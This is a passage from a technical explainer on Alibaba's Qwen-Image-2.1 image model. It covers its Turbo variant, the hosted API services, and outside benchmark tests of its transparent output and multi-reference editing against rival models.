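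If the teacher adds no new noise along the way, it always turns a given noisy latent and prompt into the same picture. The student only has to learn that one picture, so it can take a large step without the blur that normally comes from averaging over many possible pictures.

Turbo cuts the total time by less than a factor of five because the program still has to process the prompt and decode the picture. If those tasks took 3 of 30 seconds, Turbo would reduce the other 27 seconds to 5.4, for a total of 8.4 seconds. Ten reference images reduce the benefit further, since the model has to process them once regardless of the number of steps. With 4,096 tokens per image and a KV cache, Turbo reduces the attention comparisons from 9.1 billion to 3.2 billion, a factor of 2.9.

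Turbo may also make more mistakes. A distilled model copies the original imperfectly, and with only 8 steps it has fewer chances to correct an early error, such as putting a coat on the wrong person. gen-ai.news considers quality across different prompts and editing tasks the main open question. Turbo can still produce transparent images, at least in some cases, since Qwen includes them among its Turbo examples.

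A sensible workflow would be to test prompts and arrangements with Turbo, then make the final picture with the 40-step model. The user should check the final picture again, because Turbo only approximates the 40-step model and the composition may change even with the same starting noise.

### The hosted Pro and Turbo services

On 11 October 2026, Alibaba added Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro and Turbo to its Chinese AI platform. Developers can use an API to send requests from their own programs to either model on Alibaba's servers, so they don't need a suitable graphics card. The API also gives businesses a paid alternative to negotiating a licence for the weights. 杨 reports that Alibaba suggests uses such as product pictures, posters and marketing.

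When the older model Qwen-Image-2512 came out under Apache 2.0, VentureBeat presented it as an option for companies that want predictable costs and control over where the model runs. Companies have less control over both with a hosted service, because Alibaba sets the price and a studio has to send it any reference photographs, including those of products that aren't on sale yet.

The launch reports from 杨 and TMTPost's *Qwen-Image-2.1Pro和Turbo API上线千问AI平台* include no prices. Qwen-Image-3.0, a newer model on the same platform, starts at 0.18 yuan per picture generated from text, according to Wallstreetcn's *阿里云：Qwen-Image-3.0正式上线千问AI平台，权威榜单国内第一*. Qwen-Image-2.1 may have a different price, and edits with many reference images may cost more.

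It is also unclear whether each service supports both ten reference images and native transparency. 杨 gives the ten-image limit for Qwen-Image-2.1 in general and doesn't mention transparency or explain how Pro differs from the downloadable model.

| | 2.1 weights | Turbo weights | Hosted Turbo | Hosted Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising steps | 40 | 8 | 8 | Not stated |
| Ten reference images | Yes | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
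| Transparent output | Yes | Yes | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Commercial use | Separate licence | Separate licence | Promoted by Alibaba | Promoted by Alibaba |

Before committing to a service, a developer can test whether it supports ten reference images and transparency. One request should include ten clearly different objects, such as toys in ten colours, so that a missing one is easy to spot. A second should ask for a glass object on a transparent background. The service should return a PNG, not a JPEG, and its alpha channel should contain values between 0 and 1.

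## Tests of its transparency against other models, October 2026

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed outside test of Qwen-Image-2.1's transparency, comparing it with their own method, AlphaANYTHING. Six of the eight researchers list an affiliation with ByteDance, which makes the rival Seedream image models. In their results, Qwen-Image-2.1 generates transparent images from text about as well as earlier transparency systems, but its alpha channel is much less accurate than AlphaANYTHING's when it extracts an object from a picture.

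### Adding alpha to a frozen decoder

AlphaVAE and OmniAlpha changed the VAE to support alpha. AlphaANYTHING leaves an existing RGB VAE frozen and attaches a small second network, the alpha branch, to its decoder. The branch computes the alpha from intermediate results that the decoder produces at several sizes as it turns a latent into colours. Nothing passes from the branch back to the decoder, so a given latent decodes to exactly the same colours as it would without the branch.

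The team tested this one-way rule by letting alpha information feed back into the colour decoder. In the version built on Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, this raised the colour error in the extraction test from 0.075 to 0.244.

The generator also has to learn to produce latents from which the branch can recover opacity. Wang and colleagues add a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the diffusion transformer while its original weights stay fixed. For the older Qwen models, the LoRA and the branch together have about 107 million parameters, compared with 20 billion in the generator. The branch adds about a tenth of a second to a generation time of 44 seconds per picture.

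Training measures alpha errors on a stretched scale. It converts each alpha value a to

u = (2/π) arcsin √a

and, over most of the range, squares the difference between the predicted and correct u. Values near 0 and 1 lie further apart on this scale. A pixel that should have an alpha of 0 but gets 0.01 therefore costs about 100 times as much as one that should have 0.50 but gets 0.51. This helps because a faint haze over an empty canvas can be visible on any background of a different colour.

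The team then averages the errors and takes the square root, which gives more weight to defects that cover a small area. An error in 1% of the pixels counts a tenth as much as the same error across the whole picture, rather than the hundredth that a plain average would give.

### Generating transparent images from text

Wang and colleagues used two main sets of prompts. AlphaTest has 402 prompts and comes from the AlphaVAE project. The team wrote the second set, RGBA-Text, for this study. It has 294 prompts, of which 41 are about translucent materials and others are about lettering, animals, smoke and people.

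They scored the results with FID and three other automatic measures:

- CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt, using a network trained to pair images with captions.
- The aesthetic score is a network's prediction of how highly people would rate the picture's looks.
- ImageReward, the preference score, comes from a network trained on people's choices between pictures made from the same prompt.

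The program placed every image over black and over white, scored both versions and averaged the results. RGBA-Text has no reference pictures, so it has no FID score. The names in brackets are the generators that each version of AlphaANYTHING builds on.

| Model | FID, AlphaTest (lower is better) | Aesthetic, AlphaTest | Preference, AlphaTest | Preference, RGBA-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 72.3 | 5.47 | 1.16 | 0.62 |
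| OmniAlpha | 72.7 | 5.35 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| AlphaVAE | 74.3 | 5.59 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| LayerDiffuse | 81.2 | 5.52 | 1.14 | 0.59 |
| AlphaANYTHING (FLUX.1) | 77.3 | 5.71 | 1.29 | 0.76 |
| AlphaANYTHING (FLUX.2) | 75.2 | 5.64 | 1.45 | 0.98 |
| AlphaANYTHING (Qwen-Image-2512) | 75.8 | 5.68 | 1.38 | 0.95 |
| AlphaANYTHING (LongCat-Image) | 75.0 | 5.72 | 1.51 | 1.00 |

Qwen-Image-2.1 had the best FID on AlphaTest and RGBA-Text, though its lead over OmniAlpha was small. Its lead was larger on the 500 prompts for AIM-500, where it scored 69.6 against OmniAlpha's 72.3. But all four versions of AlphaANYTHING beat it on aesthetics and preference in all three sets. On CLIPScore, it came sixth of the eight models on both AlphaTest and RGBA-Text.

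The two kinds of measure may disagree because they assess different qualities. FID is low only when pictures resemble the references, which for AIM-500 are cut-outs from ordinary photographs. Networks that predict people's taste may give higher scores to more polished pictures. AlphaANYTHING was trained on 8,963 transparent pictures from another image generator, which could have made its own output look more polished.

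The underlying generators also affect the results. The version that combines the older Qwen-Image-2512 with a small add-on scored 0.95 for preference on RGBA-Text, compared with 0.62 for Qwen-Image-2.1, which has transparency built in. However, the older generator is about three times as large, and the team ran it for 50 steps with a guidance strength of 4, which normally takes 100 runs of the network. Qwen-Image-2.1 needed 40. The team ran Qwen-Image-2.1 with the step count and guidance setting that Unsloth lists as its baseline, so those settings don't seem to have put it at a disadvantage.

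None of the four measures checks alpha directly. An opaque green bottle still matches a prompt for a green glass bottle and may look attractive. FID on black and white backgrounds would pick up some of the difference, but only as part of a score for the whole set. The team doesn't give separate scores for the 41 translucent prompts, where native transparency should matter most.

### Extracting a layer from a picture

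The extraction test measures alpha. It has 735 cases drawn from 295 pictures. In each case, the model receives a picture and a description of one layer, such as a price badge or a rolling pin. The layers come from graphic-design posters (257), stylised scenes (261) and realistic scenes (217).

Each case has a reference layer, so the team could compare the results with it pixel by pixel. Alpha overlap (soft IoU) and colour error work much as they did in the tests of Qwen-Image-Layered. Total alpha error is the sum of the differences in alpha across all pixels, divided by 1,000. Edge error compares how sharply alpha changes from one pixel to the next, and LPIPS compares the finished pictures over black and white backgrounds.

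| Model | Alpha overlap (higher is better) | Colour error | Total alpha error | Edge error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 0.693 | 0.087 | 181.5 | 81.6 | 0.083 |
| OmniAlpha | 0.688 | 0.105 | 178.4 | 70.9 | 0.091 |
| AlphaANYTHING (FLUX.2) | 0.830 | 0.116 | 46.4 | 69.6 | 0.021 |
| AlphaANYTHING (Qwen-Image-Edit-2511) | 0.922 | 0.075 | 30.4 | 27.5 | 0.014 |

Qwen-Image-2.1 had the second-lowest colour error but the highest total alpha error and edge error. Its overlap was about the same as OmniAlpha's, which was very slightly higher over three runs with different starting noise. The gap to the best version of AlphaANYTHING is far too large to be due to chance, since neither model's average overlap varied by more than about 0.01 between runs.

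In a 1024 × 1024 image, Qwen-Image-2.1's total alpha error of 181.5 would be equivalent to getting 17% of the pixels completely wrong. For the best version of AlphaANYTHING, the figure would be 3%. Slightly rough edges around hair couldn't produce an error as large as 17%, so Qwen-Image-2.1 must often have got whole regions wrong.

The test measures colour only where the reference layer is visible, so a model can score well on colour even if it leaves in things it should have removed. Suppose the user asks for a poster's title, which covers 10,000 pixels, and the model returns it perfectly but also keeps a 5,000-pixel logo. The colour error is zero, but the overlap is only 10,000 / 15,000, or 0.67. If the model had moved or resized the title instead, the colours would no longer line up and the colour error would rise. The good colour score therefore fits a model that often keeps too much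 of the original picture, though averages alone can't prove it.

An average also doesn't show how the errors are spread. A model could average an overlap of 0.69 because nearly every layer is mediocre, or because three quarters of the layers score 0.92 and the rest score 0. In the second case, a designer could discard the failures and try again, but in the first they would have to repair almost every layer.

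Three people also compared the extractions without knowing which model had made them. Excluding ties, they preferred the FLUX.2 version of AlphaANYTHING to Qwen-Image-2.1 90% of the time, and the Qwen version 96% of the time. The published percentages imply that 45% of the FLUX.2 comparisons and 36% of the Qwen comparisons were ties. The study may have been small, since the percentages fit as few as 38 comparisons for the FLUX.2 version and 39 for the Qwen version. With 39 comparisons, the Qwen version would have had 24 wins, one loss and 14 ties.

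### Was the comparison fair?

The two AlphaANYTHING models in the extraction test were trained specifically for that task, on about 180,000 examples from an open collection called PrismLayersPro. Each example had a picture, an instruction and the correct layer. Qwen-Image-2.1 also generates, edits and combines pictures, and Qwen hasn't published how much extraction its training included.

This specialised training probably explains more of the gap than AlphaANYTHING's new way of measuring alpha errors. The overlap of its Qwen version fell from 0.922 to 0.883 when the team replaced that measure with a plain average of the differences in alpha, and from 0.922 to 0.901 when it stopped alpha errors from adjusting the generator. Both versions still did much better than Qwen-Image-2.1, which scored 0.693.

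The test pictures didn't come from PrismLayersPro. The posters come from a different collection, and an image generator made the other scenes. But the training and test sets both pair a short English description of one layer with a reference that keeps the layer in its original position. A model that extracts an object well but centres it on the canvas would therefore score badly, even though many designers wouldn't mind the change in position.

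The team checked more carefully that the text prompts were new. It compared RGBA-Text with the training captions and found no identical prompts and no shared runs of 12 words. However, it built the test around the same categories as its training set, which may favour AlphaANYTHING. This is less of a concern for AlphaTest and AIM-500, which other groups compiled, and AlphaANYTHING still led on aesthetics and preference there.

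The reference layers are another weak point. An image model produced them, and people then rejected those with inaccurate opacity, the wrong content or visible colour changes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these layers may not match the source picture pixel for pixel. A model that copied the source more faithfully than the reference would therefore lose points. This could explain small differences in colour or along edges, but it can't plausibly explain errors equivalent to 17% of a picture.

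The wording of the requests could matter more. The team used Qwen's official template for transparent output only in the text test. For extraction, it gave Qwen-Image-2.1 the wording designed for OmniAlpha, which includes an instruction to preserve transparency but no explicit request for a transparent background. If Qwen-Image-2.1 is as sensitive to wording in extraction as it was in the text test, some of its failures may be pictures where part of the background stayed opaque.

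Wang and colleagues tried four prompt wordings on their own models, including one that asked for RGBA format, a transparent background, and the original position and scale. The overlap hardly changed, staying between 0.922 and 0.930 for the Qwen version. They didn't test these wordings on Qwen-Image-2.1, where wording had already made a large difference. Running that model on the same 735 cases with an explicit request for a transparent background would show how much of the gap comes from the prompt.

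A company with its own engineers could instead train an alpha branch for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which underlies the best extraction model in the test. The company wouldn't need Alibaba's permission under the Apache 2.0 licence, but it would still have to check the terms of the training data.

### Does the model use the transparency it receives?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the alpha channel of a transparent input affects how Qwen-Image-2.1 edits it. They took six transparent layers and made an opaque copy of each by placing it over white and setting every alpha value to 1. They gave the model both versions with the same instruction and starting noise. The six edits were a colour change, a rotation, an object removal, an object addition, a material change and a style change.

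The paired results looked largely similar in appearance and in which parts were transparent, so the model could produce a suitable alpha channel from an input that no longer had a useful one. This isn't very surprising for a solid object on white, because the outline is easy to find and almost everything inside it should be opaque. A user with an ordinary picture of a logo on a white background may not need to cut out the logo before asking for a transparent edit.

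The experiment doesn't prove that Qwen ignores alpha, because the model may use the channel when it is available and produce a similar result without it. The test was also small and had no numerical scores. Its canvas was 1024 × 1024 pixels, a quarter of the area of Qwen's standard square format, which could have made differences in fine detail harder to notice.

A better test would use two pictures that look the same over white but have different alpha values, such as half-transparent red film and opaque pink card. A tester could give the model each picture as an RGBA file, ask it to add a small black star in one corner, and place both results over blue. If the model uses the input's alpha, the film should look purple and the card should stay pink. If both look the same, the model has probably relied on the visible colours alone.

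White lettering on a transparent canvas would test the same thing, because it disappears when flattened onto white. Until there are such results, it is safer to keep the original RGBA file for images with glass, smoke or pale text, and to compare its alpha channel with that of the edited image.

### Which rivals offer transparent output?

Wang and colleagues compared Qwen-Image-2.1 only with research systems. They didn't test commercial models from OpenAI or Google, or ByteDance's own Seedream, so their results don't show how Qwen-Image-2.1 ranks among products designers might pay for.

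The clearest commercial rival is Alibaba's own Wan2.7-Image, described in *Wan-Image*. It also has native transparency, and the Wan team presents its transparent images as ready for professional design work. The team's main human evaluation covers text-to-image generation, two kinds of editing, and series of related images, but has no separate category for transparency, so there is no direct basis for comparing the quality of its alpha channels with those of Qwen-Image-2.1.

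OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, which reached developers in 2025, has an API setting for a transparent background and can return PNG or WebP files. Later OpenAI models may not all support that setting. OpenAI has published little about how it produces the alpha channel. A transparent file doesn't prove native transparency, because a service could generate an ordinary picture and then remove the background.

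FLUX.2 Klein Base, from Black Forest Labs, produces ordinary RGB pictures, so Wang and colleagues could use it to test their add-on. The company's newer FLUX.3 Image Klein generates pictures from text and edits them with one or more reference images, according to Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes*. That description doesn't mention transparent output.

Anyone considering Google's Nano Banana or ByteDance's Seedream for this work can run the same glass-object test as for Alibaba's hosted services. Some image generators return an opaque picture with a grey-and-white checkerboard painted behind the object instead of a transparent background. If the background is transparent but the glass is opaque, the service may be using a background remover, or its model may be poor at glass.

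## How it compares with rivals at editing from reference images

Qwen-Image-2.1 accepts up to ten reference images, and its main rivals have similar or higher limits. The table shows each model's limit and the most reference images it received in the main outside tests. The rivals' limits date from 2025, so newer versions may accept a different number.

| Model | Limit given by its maker | Most references in outside tests |
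|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (Alibaba) | 10 | Not stated |
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 16 | 8 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 14 | 7 |
| FLUX.2 (Black Forest Labs) | 10 | 5 |
| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | Not confirmed | 5 |

The limit on reference images only shows how many a user can supply, not how well the model uses them. Google, for example, said at launch that Nano Banana Pro could combine 14 images but keep the likeness of only five people. In the AutoRef test by Oshima and colleagues, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 accepted five references but did badly with them.

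Alibaba's newer Qwen-Image-3.0 seems to accept only three input images, yet it did better than 2.1 on multi-image tasks in the one outside test that covers both. The evidence for this limit comes from *WeLM-Image* (2026), in which Tencent's WeChat Vision team describes its own image model. The paper gives Qwen-Image-3.0 a score on a test with up to three input images but none on a test with up to four, because of limits on input images.

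### The claim about Nano Banana 2

The Qwen team says Qwen-Image-2.1 beats Google's Nano Banana 2. According to Martindale, the claim rests on internal benchmarks, which probably means Qwen-Image-Bench.

Qwen-Image-Bench measures how well a model makes pictures from text. It scores image quality, aesthetics, how closely the picture follows the prompt, and creative generation, with prompts in English and Chinese. It uses no reference images, so beating rivals on it would not show that a model is better at combining six portraits or ten pieces of furniture.

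The scores that Tencent's team published for this benchmark don't include 2.1 or Nano Banana 2. GPT-Image-2 led with 63.2, followed by Qwen-Image-3.0 with 61.7, Nano Banana Pro with 59.8 and Seedream 5.0 Pro with 59.6. The older Qwen-Image-2512 scored 49.4. GPT-Image-2's lead shows that the benchmark doesn't automatically rank Qwen's models first. But if Nano Banana 2 scores anywhere near Nano Banana Pro, 2.1 would have to score about ten points higher than Qwen-Image-2512 to beat Nano Banana 2, which is a lot for a generator a third of Qwen-Image-2512's size.

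### A reasoning test that includes Qwen-Image-2.1

*Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an outside study from October 2026, compared 58 models and agent systems, including Qwen-Image-2.1, on RISEBench++, a set of 1,000 editing cases in English and Chinese. In each case, the model has to work out what the edited picture should show. It might have to solve a puzzle in the image, predict the result of a chemical reaction or redraw a room from another viewpoint.

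Some cases supply several images. In some of these, the images form a sequence and the model has to draw an earlier, middle or later moment. In others, it has to combine several views into one scene. These tasks need information from every image, but they differ from most of what designers do with references, such as putting a particular person in a particular coat.

Models from Google's Gemini family scored each result on whether it carried out the instruction correctly, whether it preserved what should stay the same, and whether the changed parts looked plausible. A case counts as solved only if the result gets full marks on all three criteria. The table shows the percentage of cases solved with English instructions.

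| Model | One input image | Several input images | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 56.9 | 52.6 | 56.6 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 55.4 | 44.9 | 54.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 51.3 | 44.9 | 50.8 |
| Qwen-Image-3.0 | 44.5 | 50.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | 30.2 | 32.1 | 30.3 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 27.2 | 20.5 | 26.7 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 16.9 | 19.2 | 17.1 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 15.0 | 32.1 | 16.3 |
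| FLUX.2 Klein 4B | 8.7 | 35.9 | 10.8 |

Nano Banana 2 solved about three times as many cases as Qwen-Image-2.1. Qwen's claim clearly doesn't hold for this kind of editing, though it could still be true for generating images from text.

With several input images, 2.1 did much better relative to its rivals. It came second among the open models, behind the small FLUX.2 Klein 4B, and it also beat the closed Seedream 5.0. The published percentages are consistent with 78 such cases, of which 2.1 solved 25, Nano Banana 2 solved 35 and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst solved 41. With so few cases, chance could move a model's score by about ten percentage points either way. The gap to GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst is probably real, but 2.1 and FLUX.2 Klein 4B could easily swap places on another set of cases. With Chinese instructions, 2.1 solved 30.8% of the multi-image cases and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst solved 50.0%.

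The results also suggest that, among the open editors, 2.1 handles multiple images better than its predecessor, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. It solved 25 of the 78 cases in English and 24 in Chinese, while 2511 solved 15 and 12. On single images, 2.1 did slightly worse than 2511 in English and slightly better in Chinese, so the improvement is mostly in multi-image editing.

Qwen-Image-2.1 scored twice as high on cases with several images as on cases with one, and FLUX.2 Klein 4B shows the same pattern more strongly. This suggests that the multi-image cases include more that a model with weak reasoning can solve, not that 2.1 is better at editing from several images. 2.1 did worst on logic puzzles, where it solved 2%, and on chains of three to five edits, where it solved none of 100. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst solved 27% of the puzzles and 39% of the chains.

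Much of the gap may come from reasoning rather than drawing. Yang and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, work out what the result should look like and write a more explicit prompt for the open FLUX.2 Klein 9B. This alone raised the share of solved cases from 12.9% to 40.5%. A complete agent system, which could also draw exact lines and shapes with ordinary software and check its own results, reached 48.0%. The complete system brought a smaller gain on the multi-image cases, from 30.8% to 44.9%.

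A similar system might help 2.1, but the researchers built theirs around FLUX.2 Klein 9B. Such a system could also explain why the closed Qwen-Image-2.0 solved twice as many single-image cases as 2.1, because the researchers used 2.0 through Alibaba's service, which may rewrite instructions before they reach the image model. For a designer who fully describes the intended picture, the gap between 2.1 and its rivals would be smaller than in the overall scores.

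The judge's scores are another reason for caution. On 200 edited pictures, its scores for carrying out the instruction had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average of four people's scores. The correlation was only 0.61 for preserving the original's appearance, which matters more to someone working with reference images. When there were several input images, the judge received them joined into one picture, which may make small changes to a face or label harder to detect.

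### Two to four references in MDMR-Bench

*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary design work. Of its 2,390 cases, 936 combine people, animals, objects or scenes from different images, and 982 transfer an attribute such as a hairstyle, texture or painting style. Both kinds use two to four references per case. Other cases involve posters and logos, or require the model to take several elements from one image or work out an unstated change from examples.

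This benchmark tested Qwen-Image-Edit, an earlier model, and not Qwen-Image-2.1.

For each case, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions and then answered them about the result. Some questions cover the whole request and others a single detail, such as the pattern on a sleeve. The share of favourable answers gives five scores, which the researchers combine as follows:

total = 0.20F + 0.25C + 0.25P + 0.20M + 0.10Q

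F is how well the image follows the instruction, C is how consistent it is with the references, P is how plausibly the elements fit together, M is how well it avoids unrequested changes, and Q is image quality. Quality counts for only a tenth, so a beautiful picture of the wrong person scores badly.

| Model | Combining subjects | Transferring attributes | Posters and logos | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
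| GPT-Image-2 | 91.5 | 90.2 | 87.6 | 88.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 84.9 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 77.9 | 78.6 | 72.5 | 78.8 |
| FLUX.2 | 73.5 | 47.9 | 44.0 | 51.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 66.9 | 44.1 | 39.2 | 49.9 |

FLUX.2 was the best open model, but its overall score was 37 points below GPT-Image-2's. The gap was much smaller for combining subjects, where FLUX.2 scored within five points of Seedream 5.0. Open models did far worse when they had to take only one property from an image. An open model may therefore be good enough for making a group portrait, but probably not for copying one person's hairstyle onto another.

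The overall score hides this difference because it weights all five kinds of task equally, so the 93 reasoning cases count as much as the 982 attribute transfers.

Scores fell as the number of references rose. In attribute transfer, the average across ten models was 10.6 points lower with four references than with two, and the score for fitting the elements together was 12.2 points lower. The tests with two and four references used different cases, which could explain part of the drop.

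Models often did better when several elements came from one image than when each came from a separate image. Qwen-Image-Edit scored 55.3 on that task. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because fewer images give the model a shorter sequence to process. A user whose request fails with eight separate product photographs could try putting the smaller products in one picture, though each would then have fewer pixels.

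A model can follow an instruction and still change parts of the picture it should have left alone. GPT-Image-1.5 scored 90.3 for following instructions but only 56.8 for avoiding unrequested changes. A shop that wants a new background behind its product needs the model to replace the background without altering the product.

These scores agree fairly well with people's judgements. Five people answered the same questions about 800 results without knowing which model made each one, and Gemini 3 Pro's answer matched the majority's 85% of the time.

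### Up to seven references, with layouts and arrows

Users can also show a model where things should go. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) combines one to seven reference images with one to six extra images that contain visual instructions. All 1,241 tasks include a layout made of boxes, and some add an arrow for the direction of light or wind, a body pose, or a marker for the way an object should face.

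The researchers tested Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 and 2511 but not 2.1. Their results are still relevant to 2.1 because its users can draw circles and other marks on an image.

On a ten-point scale, the best closed models scored above 8 for keeping subjects consistent with their references. Version 2511 scored 3.38, up from 2.85 for 2509. With one reference, the open models were only modestly behind the closed ones, but with five or more they fell almost to the bottom of the scale, while the closed models kept most of their consistency. Only 198 tasks have five or more references, and just five of those have seven, too few to show much about performance with seven references.

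Even the closed models had trouble with the visual instructions. Nano Banana Pro followed them best, with a score of 5.67, but often left boxes or arrows in the finished picture. GPT-Image-1.5 left far fewer marks but followed the instructions less closely, scoring 4.57. Dividing the work into several steps gave Nano Banana Pro cleaner pictures, but the model then followed the layout less well and lost some of the subjects' likeness.

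A reference image can also conflict with an instruction. If a portrait shows a face under blue neon light and an arrow indicates light from the front, the model may copy the blue light instead. All the models tended to follow lighting and wind instructions less well when the references conflicted with them. Evenly lit portraits are therefore a sensible choice for a group photograph with any model.

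Whether an instruction works better as an image or as text depends on the model. Nano Banana Pro did better with the layout image than with a detailed description of the same layout, while GPT-Image-1.5 did better with text. With text only, Nano Banana Pro did better with a moderately detailed description than with one that listed every coordinate. This test doesn't show whether Qwen-Image-2.1 handles images or text better, so a user could try both a marked-up image and a short description.

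### Tencent's multi-image comparison

Tencent's team compared WeLM-Image with other models, including Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 but not Qwen-Image-2.1, on three multi-image tests. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | MICo | OmniContext | WeGenEditBench (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 63.3 | 8.35 | 4.14 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 60.6 | 8.13 | 4.10 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 59.1 | 8.13 | 3.88 |
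| WeLM-Image | 55.4 | 7.97 | 3.91 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 51.2 | 7.99 | 3.33 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 36.5 | 7.69 | 2.81 |

Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 was close to the leaders on OmniContext, which uses up to three references, but far behind on WeGenEditBench, which uses two to four. The number of images probably doesn't fully explain the gap. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu et al., 2026) reports that multi-image instructions in WeGenEditBench average 146 tokens and assign each image a distinct role. A model can therefore do well at putting three subjects in a scene and still fail when the user attaches conditions to each one.

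Tencent researchers made WeLM-Image and helped create WeGenEditBench, so WeLM-Image's scores deserve more caution than the comparison between the other models.

A good average doesn't guarantee a usable picture. On WeGenEditBench, 108 of GPT-Image-2's multi-image results received the same total score of 4.6 out of 5, but the detailed checklists show that 44 of them failed badly on at least one requirement, such as by omitting a change. Someone preparing a product picture should check each requirement separately, even with the strongest model.

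The Tencent report also gives a rare measurement of how much additional reference images slow editing. The tests used an Nvidia H20, a data-centre graphics card, and an output of 1024 × 1024 pixels. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 took 133 seconds with one input image and 511 with four, while WeLM-Image took 68 seconds with one and 100 with four. WeLM-Image processes its references once and stores the result, as Qwen-Image-2.1 does, so each extra image added only about 11 seconds.

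The two models differ in other ways, so the cache may not account for the whole difference. But the times support the reasoning behind 2.1's design, and 2.1's times should grow much more slowly than 2511's.

### What an agent system adds to a small model

A weaker image model can make up some of the difference if another program plans and checks its work. In AutoRef, Oshima and colleagues left the image model unchanged and had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite such a program, keeping the versions that scored best on a separate set of tasks.

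The program makes three drafts. The first prompt describes the scene subject by subject. The second, where possible, tells the model to use the background or style reference as a canvas and paint the other subjects into it, which helps avoid a pasted-in look. A language model picks the better of these two drafts and lists up to five faults, each linked to a particular reference. The program then makes a third draft to fix those faults, but this replaces the earlier winner only if it has fewer serious errors or beats it in a direct comparison both when shown first and when shown second.

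The table shows scores out of 10 on tasks from MultiBanana. FLUX.2 [klein] 4B is an open model with 4 billion parameters.

| Model | 3 references | 4 references | 5 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B | 6.94 | 5.72 | 5.19 |
| FLUX.2 [klein] 4B with AutoRef | 7.76 | 7.37 | 6.36 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 7.50 | 7.20 | 6.71 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 7.86 | 7.07 | 6.60 |

With four references, the small model slightly outscored both closed models. The comparison is uneven, because each closed model made only one picture per task, without outside help. AutoRef uses GPT-5.5, a closed language model, for planning and checking, so a studio that wants to keep its reference photographs on its own computers would have to replace GPT-5.5.

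The coding agent developed the program on four-reference tasks from the same benchmark, with the same judge. The researchers kept 133 tasks aside for the final four-reference test, so the agent couldn't adapt to those. The method also improved results with three and five references, so its gains aren't limited to tasks with four.

Oshima and colleagues didn't test Qwen-Image-2.1 with AutoRef. AutoRef didn't help 2511 with five references, so it would probably help 2.1 only with numbers of references that the model can already handle some of the time.

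### Ten references remain untested

None of these tests uses ten references. VIF-Bench's overview compares eight benchmarks, including itself, and the most references any of them uses is eight, in MultiBanana. The strongest evidence that 2.1 can combine ten is still Qwen's own picture of a furnished room.

These studies don't include a blind vote on 2.1's multi-reference editing either. Wang and colleagues' blind comparison covered only transparency. A blind vote would be especially useful for faces, where automatic judges may miss small errors.

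A direct test of the ten-image limit could start with 100 sets of ten photographed objects. For each set, the tester would ask 2.1 for a room containing two of the objects, then four, six, eight and ten. Each request would keep the objects from the previous one, so a drop in score would be easier to attribute to the number of references than in MDMR-Bench, where the subjects also change. The tester would count how many objects are present and match their photographs, and how many pictures are completely correct. Running the same requests on FLUX.2 and Nano Banana Pro would show whether 2.1 handles up to ten references better than they do.
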